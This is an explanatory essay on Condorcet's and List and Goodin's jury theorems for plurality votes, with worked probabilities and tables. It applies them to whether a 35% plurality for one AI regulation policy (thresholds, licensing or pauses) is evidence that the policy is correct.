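# The plurality jury theorem and policy choices about AI with more than two options

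## From two options to many: the background

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how likely a group is to decide correctly by voting, given how likely each member is to be right alone. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first one in 1785, for votes between two answers such as "guilty" and "innocent". List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended it to votes among any number of answers, where an answer can win with far less than half the vote. Their extension bears on whether a public vote among several policies for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would be evidence that the winning policy is the right one, even if it won with only 35% of the vote.

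The 65% of voters who chose something else are the obvious reason to doubt that a policy with 35% of the vote is the right one, but they may agree only in having passed it over. If they split 20, 20, 15 and 10 among four other policies, the winner leads each of them by at least 15 percentage points. It is harder to say whether such a lead is evidence of which policy is right, and the answer depends first on whether there is a right policy to find.

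An *option* is an answer or policy that voters can choose on a given ballot, and the *menu* is the full list of options. Under *majority rule*, an option wins only if it gets more than half of the votes. Under *plurality rule*, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. The two rules pick the same winner when there are two options, but when there are more, an option can win under plurality rule with less than half of the votes, such as 35%.

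### What a vote expresses

On the epistemic view of voting, a vote is a judgment about a fact, like a juror's vote on whether the defendant did it. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, who did most to bring the term into use, gave a definition in 1986 that List and Goodin quote. Under this definition, there is a standard of correct decisions that is independent of the vote, voters express beliefs about which policy meets that standard, and they revise those beliefs partly in light of what other people believe. The *correct option* is the one that is right, or best, by that independent standard.

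A jury's verdict has a clear standard of correctness, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. The standard is less clear for policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that when a parliament decides whether to spend more on health, the correct choice depends on normative facts (what ought to matter, and how much) as well as empirical ones. The same is true of AI policy. Whether compulsory testing would prevent accidents is an empirical question, but how much delay to useful products would be worth accepting in exchange is partly a normative one. The 35% figure is therefore uninformative to anyone who denies that normative questions have correct answers.

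Jury theorems require less than full moral realism, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough, provided the society settled on it before the vote. The more common problem, according to the entry, is ambiguity. In a presidential election, for example, it may be unclear whether voters should pick the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "The best AI policy" is at least as ambiguous. It could mean best for one country or for everyone, and over five years or fifty. If the ballot doesn't specify which meaning applies, the vote count combines answers to different questions.

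On the procedural view, by contrast, there is no fact about which outcome is best apart from the procedure. A result is right because people reached it in the right way, for instance by a vote in which everyone counted equally. A strict proceduralist would therefore not treat the 35% as evidence of anything. If plurality rule was the appropriate procedure, the winning policy is right because it won. Many proceduralists doubt that plurality rule is appropriate, a complaint that goes back to Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. He objected in 1784 that voters who name only a first choice cannot fully express their views of the other options.

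In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), the philosopher David Estlund raised a simple objection to the procedural view. When people disagree over two options, nothing is fairer than flipping a coin. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could settle its laws that way, but most people would think this a bad method. Adding public debate does not answer the objection, because a random draw among the options with any support after the debate would be as fair as a vote. So people who prefer voting to a lottery seem to rely, at least a little, on the idea that voting tends to produce better answers.

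Estlund accepted only part of the epistemic view. Under his position, epistemic proceduralism, a result binds everyone because the procedure was fair and does better than chance, and it binds them even when it is wrong. The difference matters most to the losing side. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had held that a voter who loses should conclude that she was mistaken. Estlund replied that she can obey the law and still think it is bad. He also doubted that a jury theorem could give her enough reason to change her opinion, because she has no firmer grounds for believing that the other voters are competent than for believing that they got this question wrong.

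This separates two things the 35% might give a policy: a claim to become law and support for the belief that it is correct. A policy could have either without the other. The opening question is only about the second.

With two options, the epistemic and procedural views both support majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that always gives a decision, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when a voter changes sides. Proceduralists can recommend majority rule for those reasons, while epistemic democrats recommend it because of Condorcet's jury theorem.

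### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group choosing by majority rule between two options, exactly one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same *competence*, the probability of choosing the correct option from a given menu, and that this probability is greater than one half. It also assumes *independence*, meaning that one voter's error makes no other voter's error more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

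Write p for competence and n for the number of voters. The probability of a correct majority is the sum, over every number m from (n + 1)/2 up to n, of

C(n, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

where C(n, m) is the number of ways of picking m voters out of n. Take 51 voters who are each right with probability 0.6. A correct majority needs at least 26 of them, and the sum comes to 0.926. A single one of these voters would be wrong four times in ten, and the 51 together are wrong about once in fourteen.

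The reason that extra voters help is easiest to see by adding them two at a time. Two new voters can change the result only if the existing group is one vote away from changing its mind. Let k be the number of votes that makes a bare majority, so that n = 2k − 1. The newcomers rescue a wrong decision if the correct side was one vote behind and both newcomers are right, which has probability C(n, k) · pᵏ⁺¹ · (1 − p)ᵏ. They spoil a correct decision if the correct side was one vote ahead and both are wrong, which has probability C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹. The net gain is

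C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᵏ · (2p − 1)

and this is positive exactly when p is above one half. Going from one voter to three at p = 0.6, for example, adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so three voters are right with probability 0.648. That the probability goes all the way to 1 follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large group the share of correct votes will almost certainly lie close to p, and if p is above one half then so, almost certainly, is the share.

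How fast this happens depends heavily on p. List and Goodin calculate that a group of 101 is right with probability 0.979 when p is 0.6, but only 0.580 when p is 0.51, and that even 1,001 voters reach only 0.737 at that level. When p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If the 51 voters had a competence of 0.4, their majority would be correct with probability 0.074.

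Political theorists were slow to take up the theorem and have never agreed about it. It was largely forgotten after Condorcet's death until the economist Duncan Black revived interest in it in 1958, and Black himself dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is friendlier to jury theorems in general, treats the promise of near-infallible crowds as a reason to suspect the theorem's premises. Another objection is that the original theorem covers only ballots with two options.

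### Why two options are too few

Estlund observed that the theorem assumes only two alternatives. Some political questions do seem to have only two, such as his examples of whether to raise the speed limit and whether to forbid abortion. But rejecting a proposal can leave many options open. A legislature that votes against raising the speed limit can still lower it, or enforce the present one more strictly. The two options on the ballot came from a much larger set, and Estlund thought one would want to know how that set was narrowed to these two.

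In a passage that List and Goodin quote, the political scientist William Riker wrote that politics usually offers many options, that majority decision requires someone to cut them to two, and that the method of cutting usually determines which two are left. He thought no method was particularly fair, since "all methods can be rigged".

An invented example shows how much can turn on this. Suppose that 100 voters rank three AI policies, A, B and C:

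| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

When only two policies are on the ballot, A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. An official who knows the rankings can therefore get any of the three adopted by choosing which one to leave out. With all three on the ballot, A wins under plurality rule with 35%.

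Circular patterns like this one may be rare. List and Goodin argue that in a large electorate the risk of them nearly disappears if voters lean even slightly towards the correct option. This somewhat reduces the worry about rigging, but voters still cannot choose the correct option if it is missing from the ballot, however competent they are.

In 1984, Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman suggested that a group could apply Condorcet's theorem to a large choice by splitting it into a series of two-way votes. With eight options, the group would need three votes. If the majority is right with probability 0.926 in each vote, and the three votes are independent, the group reaches the correct option with probability 0.926³, or about 0.79, which is still fairly high. But this method assumes that voters are more often right than wrong in every vote, and someone still has to decide how to group the options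 for each one.

The competence premise is also harder to believe when there are many options. A voter who picks at random among five options is right 20% of the time. A voter who is right 35% of the time does much better than chance but still falls well short of the one half that Condorcet requires. List and Goodin proved that such voters may be good enough under plurality rule. The correct option almost certainly wins a large vote if each voter is more likely to choose it than to choose the *strongest rival*, the wrong option that a voter is most likely to choose. A winning share of 35% therefore does not, by itself, mean that the answer to the opening question is no.

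### Thresholds, licences and pauses

Three kinds of AI policy will serve as test cases. A *compute threshold* is the number of computing operations used in training above which legal duties apply to a model. *Licensing* requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing certain models. A *pause* is a temporary or conditional halt to training or releasing certain models. All three are active proposals or laws as of December 2026.

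The US Congress has versions of each before it. According to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would require transparency and incident reports from developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime, requiring approval before an advanced model is released. It also describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that comes closest to a pause. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders and let a federal AI standards centre limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow.

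Support for slowing down extends beyond Congress. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides cites as the prompt for a further bill. They asked the government to back work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, which is a request for the ability to slow it more than for a halt. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. In the poll it describes, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. None of these answers is a policy, so people who agree that AI is developing too fast can still disagree about what to do.

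They may also want several things at once. An *instrument* is a single regulatory tool, such as a licence, an audit or a reporting duty, and a *package* specifies whether each instrument is adopted. The SAFE AI Act draft, for example, combines safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, legal liability and halting orders in one bill. Options are *exclusive* if no two can be adopted together, and *exhaustive* if they include every possible answer. The options on a ballot that listed only "threshold", "licensing" and "pause" would be neither. List and Goodin assume that exactly one option is correct and take the options as given. They say that who sets the agenda is important but outside their subject. In Congress the agenda is still unsettled. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI, and each combines the instruments differently.

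## The plurality theorem: statement, proof and numbers

List and Goodin start from a menu of k options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter names one option, and all voters share the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ of naming option 1, option 2 and so on. They vote independently, and nobody votes tactically. The only demand on their knowledge is that the correct option's probability must be higher than the probability of each wrong option. From this, List and Goodin prove two propositions:

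1. The correct option is more likely than any other option to be the plurality winner.
2. As the number of voters tends to infinity, the probability that the correct option is the plurality winner converges to 1.

"Winner" here means sole winner, so a tie for first place counts as a failure.

These conditions do not require competence above one half. In 1997 the philosopher Gerald Gaus objected to Condorcet's theorem that there is no reason to think people are generally more likely to be right than wrong. The objection is less serious under plurality rule, because the winner only has to get more votes than each rival, not more than all of them combined. Suppose that voters choose the correct option with probability 0.30 and four wrong options with probabilities 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. Each voter is wrong 70% of the time, but the wrong votes are split among four options. With 51 such voters,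 the correct option wins under plurality rule with probability 0.653, although the probability that it gets more than half of the votes is only about 0.001.

### Why the correct option is the likeliest winner

The proof of the first proposition compares the correct option with one rival at a time. Write p for competence and q for the probability that a voter names the rival. If the correct option gets a votes out of n and the rival gets b, the multinomial formula gives the probability of the whole count as

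n! / (a! · b! · …) × pᵃ · qᵇ · …

The fraction is the number of ways n voters could produce this count, and the dots stand for the matching terms for the other options.

If the rival wins a count, b is larger than a, and exchanging those two totals makes the correct option win. In the count's probability, the exchange changes only the powers of p and q, so the new count is (p/q)ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as probable as the old one. This factor is above 1 because p is larger than q. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, 51 voters might split 17, 20 and 14, so that the strongest rival wins. A split of 20, 17 and 14 is (0.40/0.35)³, or about 1.49, times as probable.

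Each count in which the rival wins has exactly one such partner in which the correct option wins, and the partner is more probable. Adding up the probabilities of all the counts therefore gives the correct option a better chance of winning than the rival. The argument applies to every rival and to an electorate of any size.

### Why a large electorate almost never misses

The second proposition follows from the law of large numbers, which List and Goodin explain with a fair coin. A hundred tosses might easily come out 60 to 40, and a thousand might come out 530 to 470. The second result is further from an even split in number of tosses (30 rather than 10) but closer as a share of the total (3% rather than 10%). Similarly, as the electorate grows, each option's share of the vote settles towards the probability that a voter chooses it.

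To see why that is enough, let d be the gap between the correct option's probability and that of its strongest rival. If every option's share of the vote differs from its probability by less than d/2, the correct option wins the most votes. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, d is 0.05, so the correct option would get more than 37.5% of the vote and each rival less. By the law of large numbers, the probability that any given share differs by d/2 or more tends to zero as the number of voters grows. Because there are only k shares, the probability that at least one of them differs by that much also tends to zero.

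This argument holds however small the gap is, as long as it is not zero. The size of the gap does affect how many voters are needed, but the two propositions provide no way to estimate that number.

### Likeliest, likely and almost certain

List and Goodin prove that the correct option is more likely to win than any other option, whatever the size of the electorate. It may still be less likely than not to win, depending on the size of the electorate and on the gap. Its probability of winning approaches 1 only as the electorate grows without bound.

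Their calculations show how much these can differ. In the table, the first probability in each row is for the correct option, and the other columns give that option's chance of winning outright. List and Goodin did not calculate the five-option rows beyond 301 voters.

| Voter's probabilities | 11 voters | 51 | 101 | 301 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.737 |
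| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.407 | 0.489 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.965 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.980 | ≈ 1 |
| 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.157 | 0.214 | 0.243 | 0.308 | – |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.653 | 0.812 | 0.980 | – |

If each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and the other two with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option is the most likely winner with 11 voters, but it wins less than half of the time. Its probability of winning rises to 0.605 with 51 voters and 0.965 with 1,001. If the probabilities are instead 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option is again the most likely winner with 51 voters, but its probability of winning is only 0.338, against 0.286 for each rival. Even with 1,001 voters, it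 stays below one half.

The rows also show that competence alone is a poor guide to how well a group does. With 51 voters or more, voters with a competence of 0.51 choosing between two options do worse than the voters in the four-option row above, whose competence is 0.40. The two-option voters lean towards the right answer by only two percentage points, compared with ten for the four-option voters.

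The theorem and these numbers describe how likely each option is to win, given which one is correct. Someone looking at a result needs to know how likely the winner is to be correct. List and Goodin note that, by Bayesian reasoning, the winner is more likely than any other option to be correct if first choices are the only information. This inference also assumes that the options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, and that voters are equally good at recognising the correct option whichever it is.

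Suppose the 100 invented voters who split 35, 33 and 32 over policies A, B and C pick the correct policy with probability 0.40 and each wrong one with probability 0.30. That split is then (0.40/0.30)², or 1.78, times as probable if A is correct as if B is, and (0.40/0.30)³, or 2.37, times as probable if A is correct as if C is. The probability that A is correct rises from one third before the vote to 0.50. If 1,000 voters had split in the same proportions, A's lead over B would be 20 votes instead of two, and the probability would be above 0.99. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the winner's lead in votes and the voters' competence, so the winning percentage alone is a poor guide to it.

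### When "better than chance" is not enough

List and Goodin say that voters only need to do better than a random guess, which among k options is right with probability 1/k, but they limit this claim to the case in which errors fall evenly on all the wrong options. In that case, a voter with competence above 1/k must choose each wrong option with probability below 1/k.

Errors are often spread unevenly across the wrong options, and competence above 1/k then does not ensure that the correct option is likely to win. If we reverse the first two figures of the earlier example, voters choose the correct option with probability 0.35, one wrong option with 0.40 and the other with 0.25. Voters still do better than chance, since 0.35 is more than one third. But the more popular wrong option now has the winning probabilities that the correct option had before. It wins with probability 0.605 among 51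 voters and 0.965 among 1,001, so enlarging the electorate makes the correct option more likely to lose.

Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, state the general rule for independent voters. As the electorate grows, the correct option's chance of winning tends to 1 if a voter is more likely to choose it than any other option, and to 0 if a voter is more likely to choose some wrong option. If the correct option is one of r options tied for most likely to be chosen, its chance of winning tends to 1/r.

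Unevenness can also be harmless. In the original example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the strongest rival attracts more than a third of voters, and the correct option still wins in the long run. The long-run winner depends only on which option has the highest probability. The vote count doesn't show whether that option is correct, because a large electorate will produce a clear winner whether voters tend towards the truth or towards the same mistake.

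### How many voters it takes

We can derive a rough formula for the size of the electorate by considering only the correct option and its strongest rival. Each vote counts as +1 if it goes to the correct option, −1 if it goes to the rival and 0 otherwise. The correct option beats the rival exactly when the total is above zero.

With d = p − q as before, a single vote has an average score of d and a variance of p + q − d². The total of n votes therefore has an average of nd and a standard deviation of √(n(p + q − d²)). In a large electorate the total follows a normal curve closely, and a normally distributed quantity is above zero with probability 0.95 when its average is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Setting nd equal to 1.645 standard deviations and solving for n gives

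n ≈ 1.645² × (p + q − d²) / d²

For 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, this comes to about 810 voters. List and Goodin calculated probabilities of 0.918 for 601 voters and 0.965 for 1,001, so the approximation fits well. The third option is 15 points behind the first and hardly affects the answer.

When two rivals are equally strong, the correct option has to beat both. Its probability of failing against at least one is at most the sum of its probabilities of failing against each. A 2.5% risk of failure against each is therefore low enough, which means replacing 1.645 with 1.96. For 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the result is about 25,700, so 26,000 voters are enough for a 95% chance of success. Slightly fewer would do, because the sum double-counts cases in which the correct option falls behind both rivals.

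The square of d in the denominator dominates everything else. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of voters needed:

| Voter's probabilities | Gap | Voters for about 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10 | 265 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 | 25,700 |
| 0.335, 0.3325, 0.3325 | 0.0025 | 410,000 |
| 0.3334, 0.3333, 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 256 million |

List and Goodin conclude that a city-sized electorate is enough even in the worst case. This is right for the worst case they calculated, in the third row, but their theorem sets no minimum gap, and the last row also satisfies its conditions. By the same formula, with three options and two equally strong rivals, 1,000 independent voters can reliably pick the correct option only if the gap is at least about five percentage points.

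Adding options may further increase the number of voters needed. In *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2011) studied voters who each receive a noisy signal about which option is best and must turn it into a vote. They proved that plurality voting can find the best option given enough voters, and that the number needed grows at least with the cube of the number of options. If it grows exactly with the cube, doubling the number of options requires eight times as many voters. In List and Goodin's model, adding options does not have this effect by itself, because they take the voters' probabilities as given without modelling how voters arrive at them.

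### Does each added voter help?

When an odd-sized group chooses between two options, each extra pair of voters makes a correct majority more probable, which *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) also proves. For plurality voting among more than two options, List and Goodin proved only what happens as the number of voters approaches infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as a conjecture that the probability of a correct plurality rises steadily as the group grows. Braha and de Aguiar restate the limit result but do not prove this conjecture.

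Whether the conjecture is true depends on how ties are counted. It is false if a tie counts as a failure, as it does in List and Goodin's figures. Three voters who each choose the correct option with probability 0.40, and the other two with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, do worse than one such voter. They choose the correct option outright with probability only 0.352, because each option gets one vote with probability 0.21. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, even 51 voters do slightly worse than one (0.338 against 0.34). An odd number of voters rules out ties between two options but not among three, since five voters can split 2, 2 and 1.

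The conjecture is true if a lottery settles ties, and it has a short proof. One new vote can change the correct option's chances only by making or breaking a tie for first place.

The first case is a new vote that makes a tie. It helps the correct option if that option was one vote behind, and hurts it if it was leading. Because the tied options all have the same number of votes, the last vote is equally likely to have gone to any of them. If two options are tied, the correct option is therefore as likely to have gained half a chance of winning as to have lost half. With more than two, the possible losses are smaller but more numerous, and they still balance the possible gain exactly.

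The remaining case is an added vote that breaks a tie. If the correct option is in the tie, it is more likely to receive the deciding vote than any option it is tied with, because its probability is higher. So an added voter never lowers the correct option's chance of winning, and raises it whenever such a tie was possible. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, that chance is 0.400 with one or two voters, 0.422 with three and 0.436 with four.

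### Plurality against other voting rules

Plurality rule uses only voters' first choices. List and Goodin compared it with four rules that require voters to rank all the options. The pairwise rule picks the option that beats every other in two-way majority votes, if there is one. With three options, the Borda count gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, and the highest total wins. The Hare system repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places until one is left. The Coombs system instead removes the option with the most last places each time.

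To compare these rules, List and Goodin had to derive probabilities of full rankings from probabilities of first choices. They imagined each voter drawing options from an urn. The first draw picks the voter's first choice with the usual probabilities. The voter then removes that option and draws again, with the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1. If the probabilities are 0.40 for the correct option and 0.30 for each of the other two, a voter who wrongly puts option 2 first has a 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, chance of putting the correct option second. Even mistaken voters therefore tend to rank the correct option above the remaining wrong one, but plurality rule doesn't use that information.

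The table gives the probability that the correct option is the sole winner among 51 voters.

| Voter's probabilities | Borda | Coombs | Pairwise | Hare | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| 0.51, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.760 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.666 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.348 | 0.369 | 0.338 |
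| 0.335, 0.3325, 0.3325 | 0.326 | 0.339 | 0.315 | 0.338 | 0.311 |

Two of these numbers differ from the article's summary table. For Coombs in the 0.40 row, the table has 0.775 and the appendix has 0.755. For plurality in the 0.34 row, the table has 0.333 and the appendix has 0.338. The 0.775 must be a misprint, because each of the two wrong options wins under Coombs with probability 0.119, and the three probabilities would add up to more than 1. Borda, at 0.760, is therefore the best rule in the 0.40 row.

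List and Goodin conclude that the rules differ little in how well they find the truth, and that people can choose among them on procedural grounds. They cite the bottom row, where the worst rule is only a few percentage points behind the best. But every rule does badly in that row, because 51 voters are far too few for so small a gap in probability, and every rule does well in the top row. The rules can differ most in the rows between, and in the 0.40 row Borda beats plurality by more than nine percentage points.

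Part of that difference is due to ties. The appendix makes it possible to separate the votes that a wrong option wins from the votes that nobody wins:

| Rule (0.40, 0.30, 0.30; 51 voters) | Correct option wins | A wrong option wins | No sole winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.666 | 0.266 | 0.068 |
| Pairwise | 0.740 | 0.218 | 0.042 |
| Borda | 0.760 | 0.206 | 0.034 |
| Hare | 0.737 | 0.252 | 0.011 |
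| Coombs | 0.755 | 0.238 | 0.007 |

Plurality elects a wrong option only slightly more often than Hare does, but six percentage points more often than Borda, which is a substantial difference.

Another way to measure the loss is in voters. According to the appendix, Borda with 31 voters reaches 0.666, the same as plurality with 51, so giving up the rest of the ranking is equivalent to losing about two voters in five. That is a large loss for a committee, but it hardly matters for a national electorate, because six million voters do as well as ten million for almost any gap large enough to matter. List and Goodin's conclusion is sound for mass votes but understates the loss for small bodies. It also depends on the urn, which they chose as one plausible method among many, and on voters being equally honest under every rule.

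### Condorcet's own answer

According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, Condorcet thought that plurality rule should be rejected unless one candidate had a majority of first places, because a plurality winner can lose a two-way vote against another option. Borda worked out that the winner needs more than (k − 1)/k of the first places, where k is the number of options, to guarantee that plurality, his own count and the pairwise rule agree. That threshold is two thirds with three options and four fifths with five, so a winner with 35% is far below either.

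Condorcet instead treated a choice among many options as a set of two-way comparisons. His text is so obscure that one commentator thought it hopeless to find out what he meant, but the economist Peyton Young reconstructed the argument in modern statistical terms in 1988. Young's version assumes that there is a true ranking of the options from best to worst. Each voter compares every pair of options and has the same probability, above one half, of judging each pair correctly. The task is to find the ranking most likely to have produced the votes.

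This is maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the hypothesis that makes the observed data most probable. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses the same idea to justify majority rule between two options. With more options, each pairwise judgment that agrees with a ranking makes that ranking more probable by the same factor, so the most probable ranking is the one that agrees with the most judgments.

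The invented voters with 35, 33 and 32 first choices, whose two-way majorities form a cycle, illustrate the method. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the 67 who prefer A to B, the 68 who prefer B to C and the 35 who prefer A to C, which makes 170 judgments. The ranking B, C, A agrees with 166, and C, A, B with 164. The other three rankings agree with far fewer. Condorcet's method therefore chooses A, B, C, which overrules only the smallest majority, the 65 who prefer C to A.

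Finding the most probable ranking is a different problem from finding the option that is most probably best, since several rankings put the same option first. According to List and Goodin's summary of Young's result, the option most likely to be best depends on how well the voters judge pairs. It is the pairwise winner if they are nearly always right, and the Borda winner if they are barely better than a coin toss. In the example, the Borda count also favours A, but only narrowly. A wins 102 of the pairwise judgments that involve it, B wins 101 and C wins 97.

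The second half of Young's result fits the comparison of voting rules above. Under the urn model, a voter with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 ranks the correct option above a given rival with probability 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. That is fairly close to one half, and Borda did best in that row. The fit is only suggestive, because the two models make different assumptions about voters. List and Goodin object that Young treats a voter's judgments of different pairs as independent. Someone who thinks that A is better than B and B is better than C can hardly decide separately whether A is better than C.

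The Borda count and the pairwise rule need voters' second choices, which many ballots do not collect. If voters name only one option, plurality is the obvious rule, though the choice of rule may not matter much in a very large electorate. In *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory*, Kalai and Mossel (2017) studied rules for single-choice ballots that treat voters alike, treat options alike and never make a winner lose because it gained votes. They proved that every such rule almost certainly elects the option that voters are most likely to name, if its lead in probability is large enough. The required lead shrinks as the number of voters, n, grows, but only in proportion to log log n / log n. The lead that plurality needs shrinks much faster, as 1/√n.

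Single-choice ballots also strengthen the procedural case for plurality. List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting* mentions his 2006 article with Goodin, which extends May's theorem from majority rule to plurality rule when voters' first choices are the only information available.

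## What the theorem needs from voters

List and Goodin's theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other, errs independently and votes honestly. Real voters read the same newspapers, argue with their friends and sometimes vote tactically. A large electorate can still choose correctly despite some of this, but a single source that many voters trust can be enough to make a wrong option win if that source is mistaken.

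### One report, many readers

Suppose A is the correct option of three, and voters left to themselves choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. A large group of them almost certainly elects A. Then an institute publishes a report that wrongly concludes that B is best. If 30% of voters adopt its conclusion and the rest vote as before, B gets that 30% plus another 21% (0.7 × 0.30) from everyone else. B now has 51%, against 28% for A and 21% for C, so most voters choose the same wrong option because of one report.

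The report could still change the winner if far fewer voters followed it. Among voters who ignore the report, A leads B by ten percentage points, so B overtakes A once more than one in eleven voters follow it.

Now suppose the institute is right 80% of the time and its mistakes favour B and C equally often. Before the report appears, each voter has a 0.52 chance of voting for A and a 0.24 chance of voting for each rival, so by that measure the report makes voters more competent. But a large vote is now right only when the report is right, which is 80% of the time. The report still helps a small group, raising the probability that 51 of these voters elect A from 0.666 to about 0.80.

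The theorem doesn't apply here, whichever way we describe the voters. If we average over what the report might say, they are competent but not independent, because its followers all choose wrongly when it is misleading. If we take it as given that the report is misleading, they are independent, but each is more likely to choose B than A.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a more general version of this in 2004. If all voters rely on a few sources, even a huge electorate can be no more reliable than those sources, as Pivato (2017) summarises their result in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*.

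### How much correlation is too much

Pivato also proved a result that allows some correlation between voters. Suppose every voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any rival, by at least some fixed margin. The probability of a correct result then tends to 1 as the electorate grows, provided that the average covariance between two voters' errors, taken over all pairs, shrinks to zero. Under plurality rule, this covariance is the probability that the two voters choose the same option, minus what that probability would be if they voted independently with the same individual chances of choosing each option.

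The reason is a short calculation. Write σ for the average variance of a single vote and κ for the average covariance. The variance of the overall vote shares among n voters is then

σ/n + (1 − 1/n) · κ

The first term goes to zero as n grows, but the second does so only if κ also goes to zero. If both terms go to zero, the correct option wins for the same reason as with independent voters.

In the example of the report, two voters name the same option with probability 0.416, compared with 0.386 if they were independent. The covariance is only 0.031, but it is the same for every pair of voters, however many there are, so the vote never becomes more reliable than the report.

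Influence among friends is less of a problem. If each of ten million voters makes errors correlated with those of 100 acquaintances, only one pair of voters in 100,000 is correlated. Pivato shows that such networks meet his condition as long as the average number of acquaintances grows more slowly than the population. Negative covariance does no harm either, which he takes as an argument for a free press that exposes voters to opposing opinions.

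### When honest voters get stuck

Voters who all want the correct option to win may still have a reason not to vote for the one they think is correct. A tactical voter asks which option is probably correct if the race is close enough for one vote to change the result. In an *equilibrium*, no voter can make the correct option more likely to win by changing only her own vote.

Goertz (2019) proved in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Large Poisson Elections with Multiple Alternatives* that, for any number of options, there is an equilibrium in which a large plurality vote almost certainly elects the correct one. In her model, each voter has a piece of private evidence that points to one option, and voters can abstain. Evidence for an option has to be more common when that option is correct than when any other option is. Even then, it does not have to be the most common kind of evidence, so this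 premise is weaker than List and Goodin's.

In the following invented example, the three options are equally likely to be correct, and evidence for A is hard to come by:

| Correct option | Voters with evidence for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| C | 25% | 35% | 40% |

If all voters follow their own evidence, B and C each win when correct, but A comes last when it is correct. Voters with evidence for B or C could fix this by abstaining a quarter of the time. A would then lead by 30% to 26.25% when A is correct. When B is correct, B would have 30%, C 26.25% and A 25%. When C is correct, the figures for B and C would swap.

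Goertz's proof uses an adjustment of this kind to show that some pattern of voting works. The best possible pattern must work at least as well, and it is an equilibrium because all the voters want the same thing. If one voter could improve the result by voting differently, the pattern would not be the best.

But voters may never get there. Suppose 10,000 voters expect each other to follow their own evidence, and one whose evidence favours B considers abstaining to help A. If A is correct, her vote matters only if A has caught up with both B and C, from five points behind each. A tie between B and C would not matter to her, since both are wrong. If B or C is correct, her vote matters whenever those two are level, which is thousands of times more likely than A catching up with both. So she assumes the choice is between B and C, and votes for B because her evidence favours it.

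Voters with evidence for C reason the same way. Those with evidence for A have no reason to prefer B to C, or C to B, so they still vote for A. No voter can do better by changing only their own vote, and A almost always loses when it is correct.

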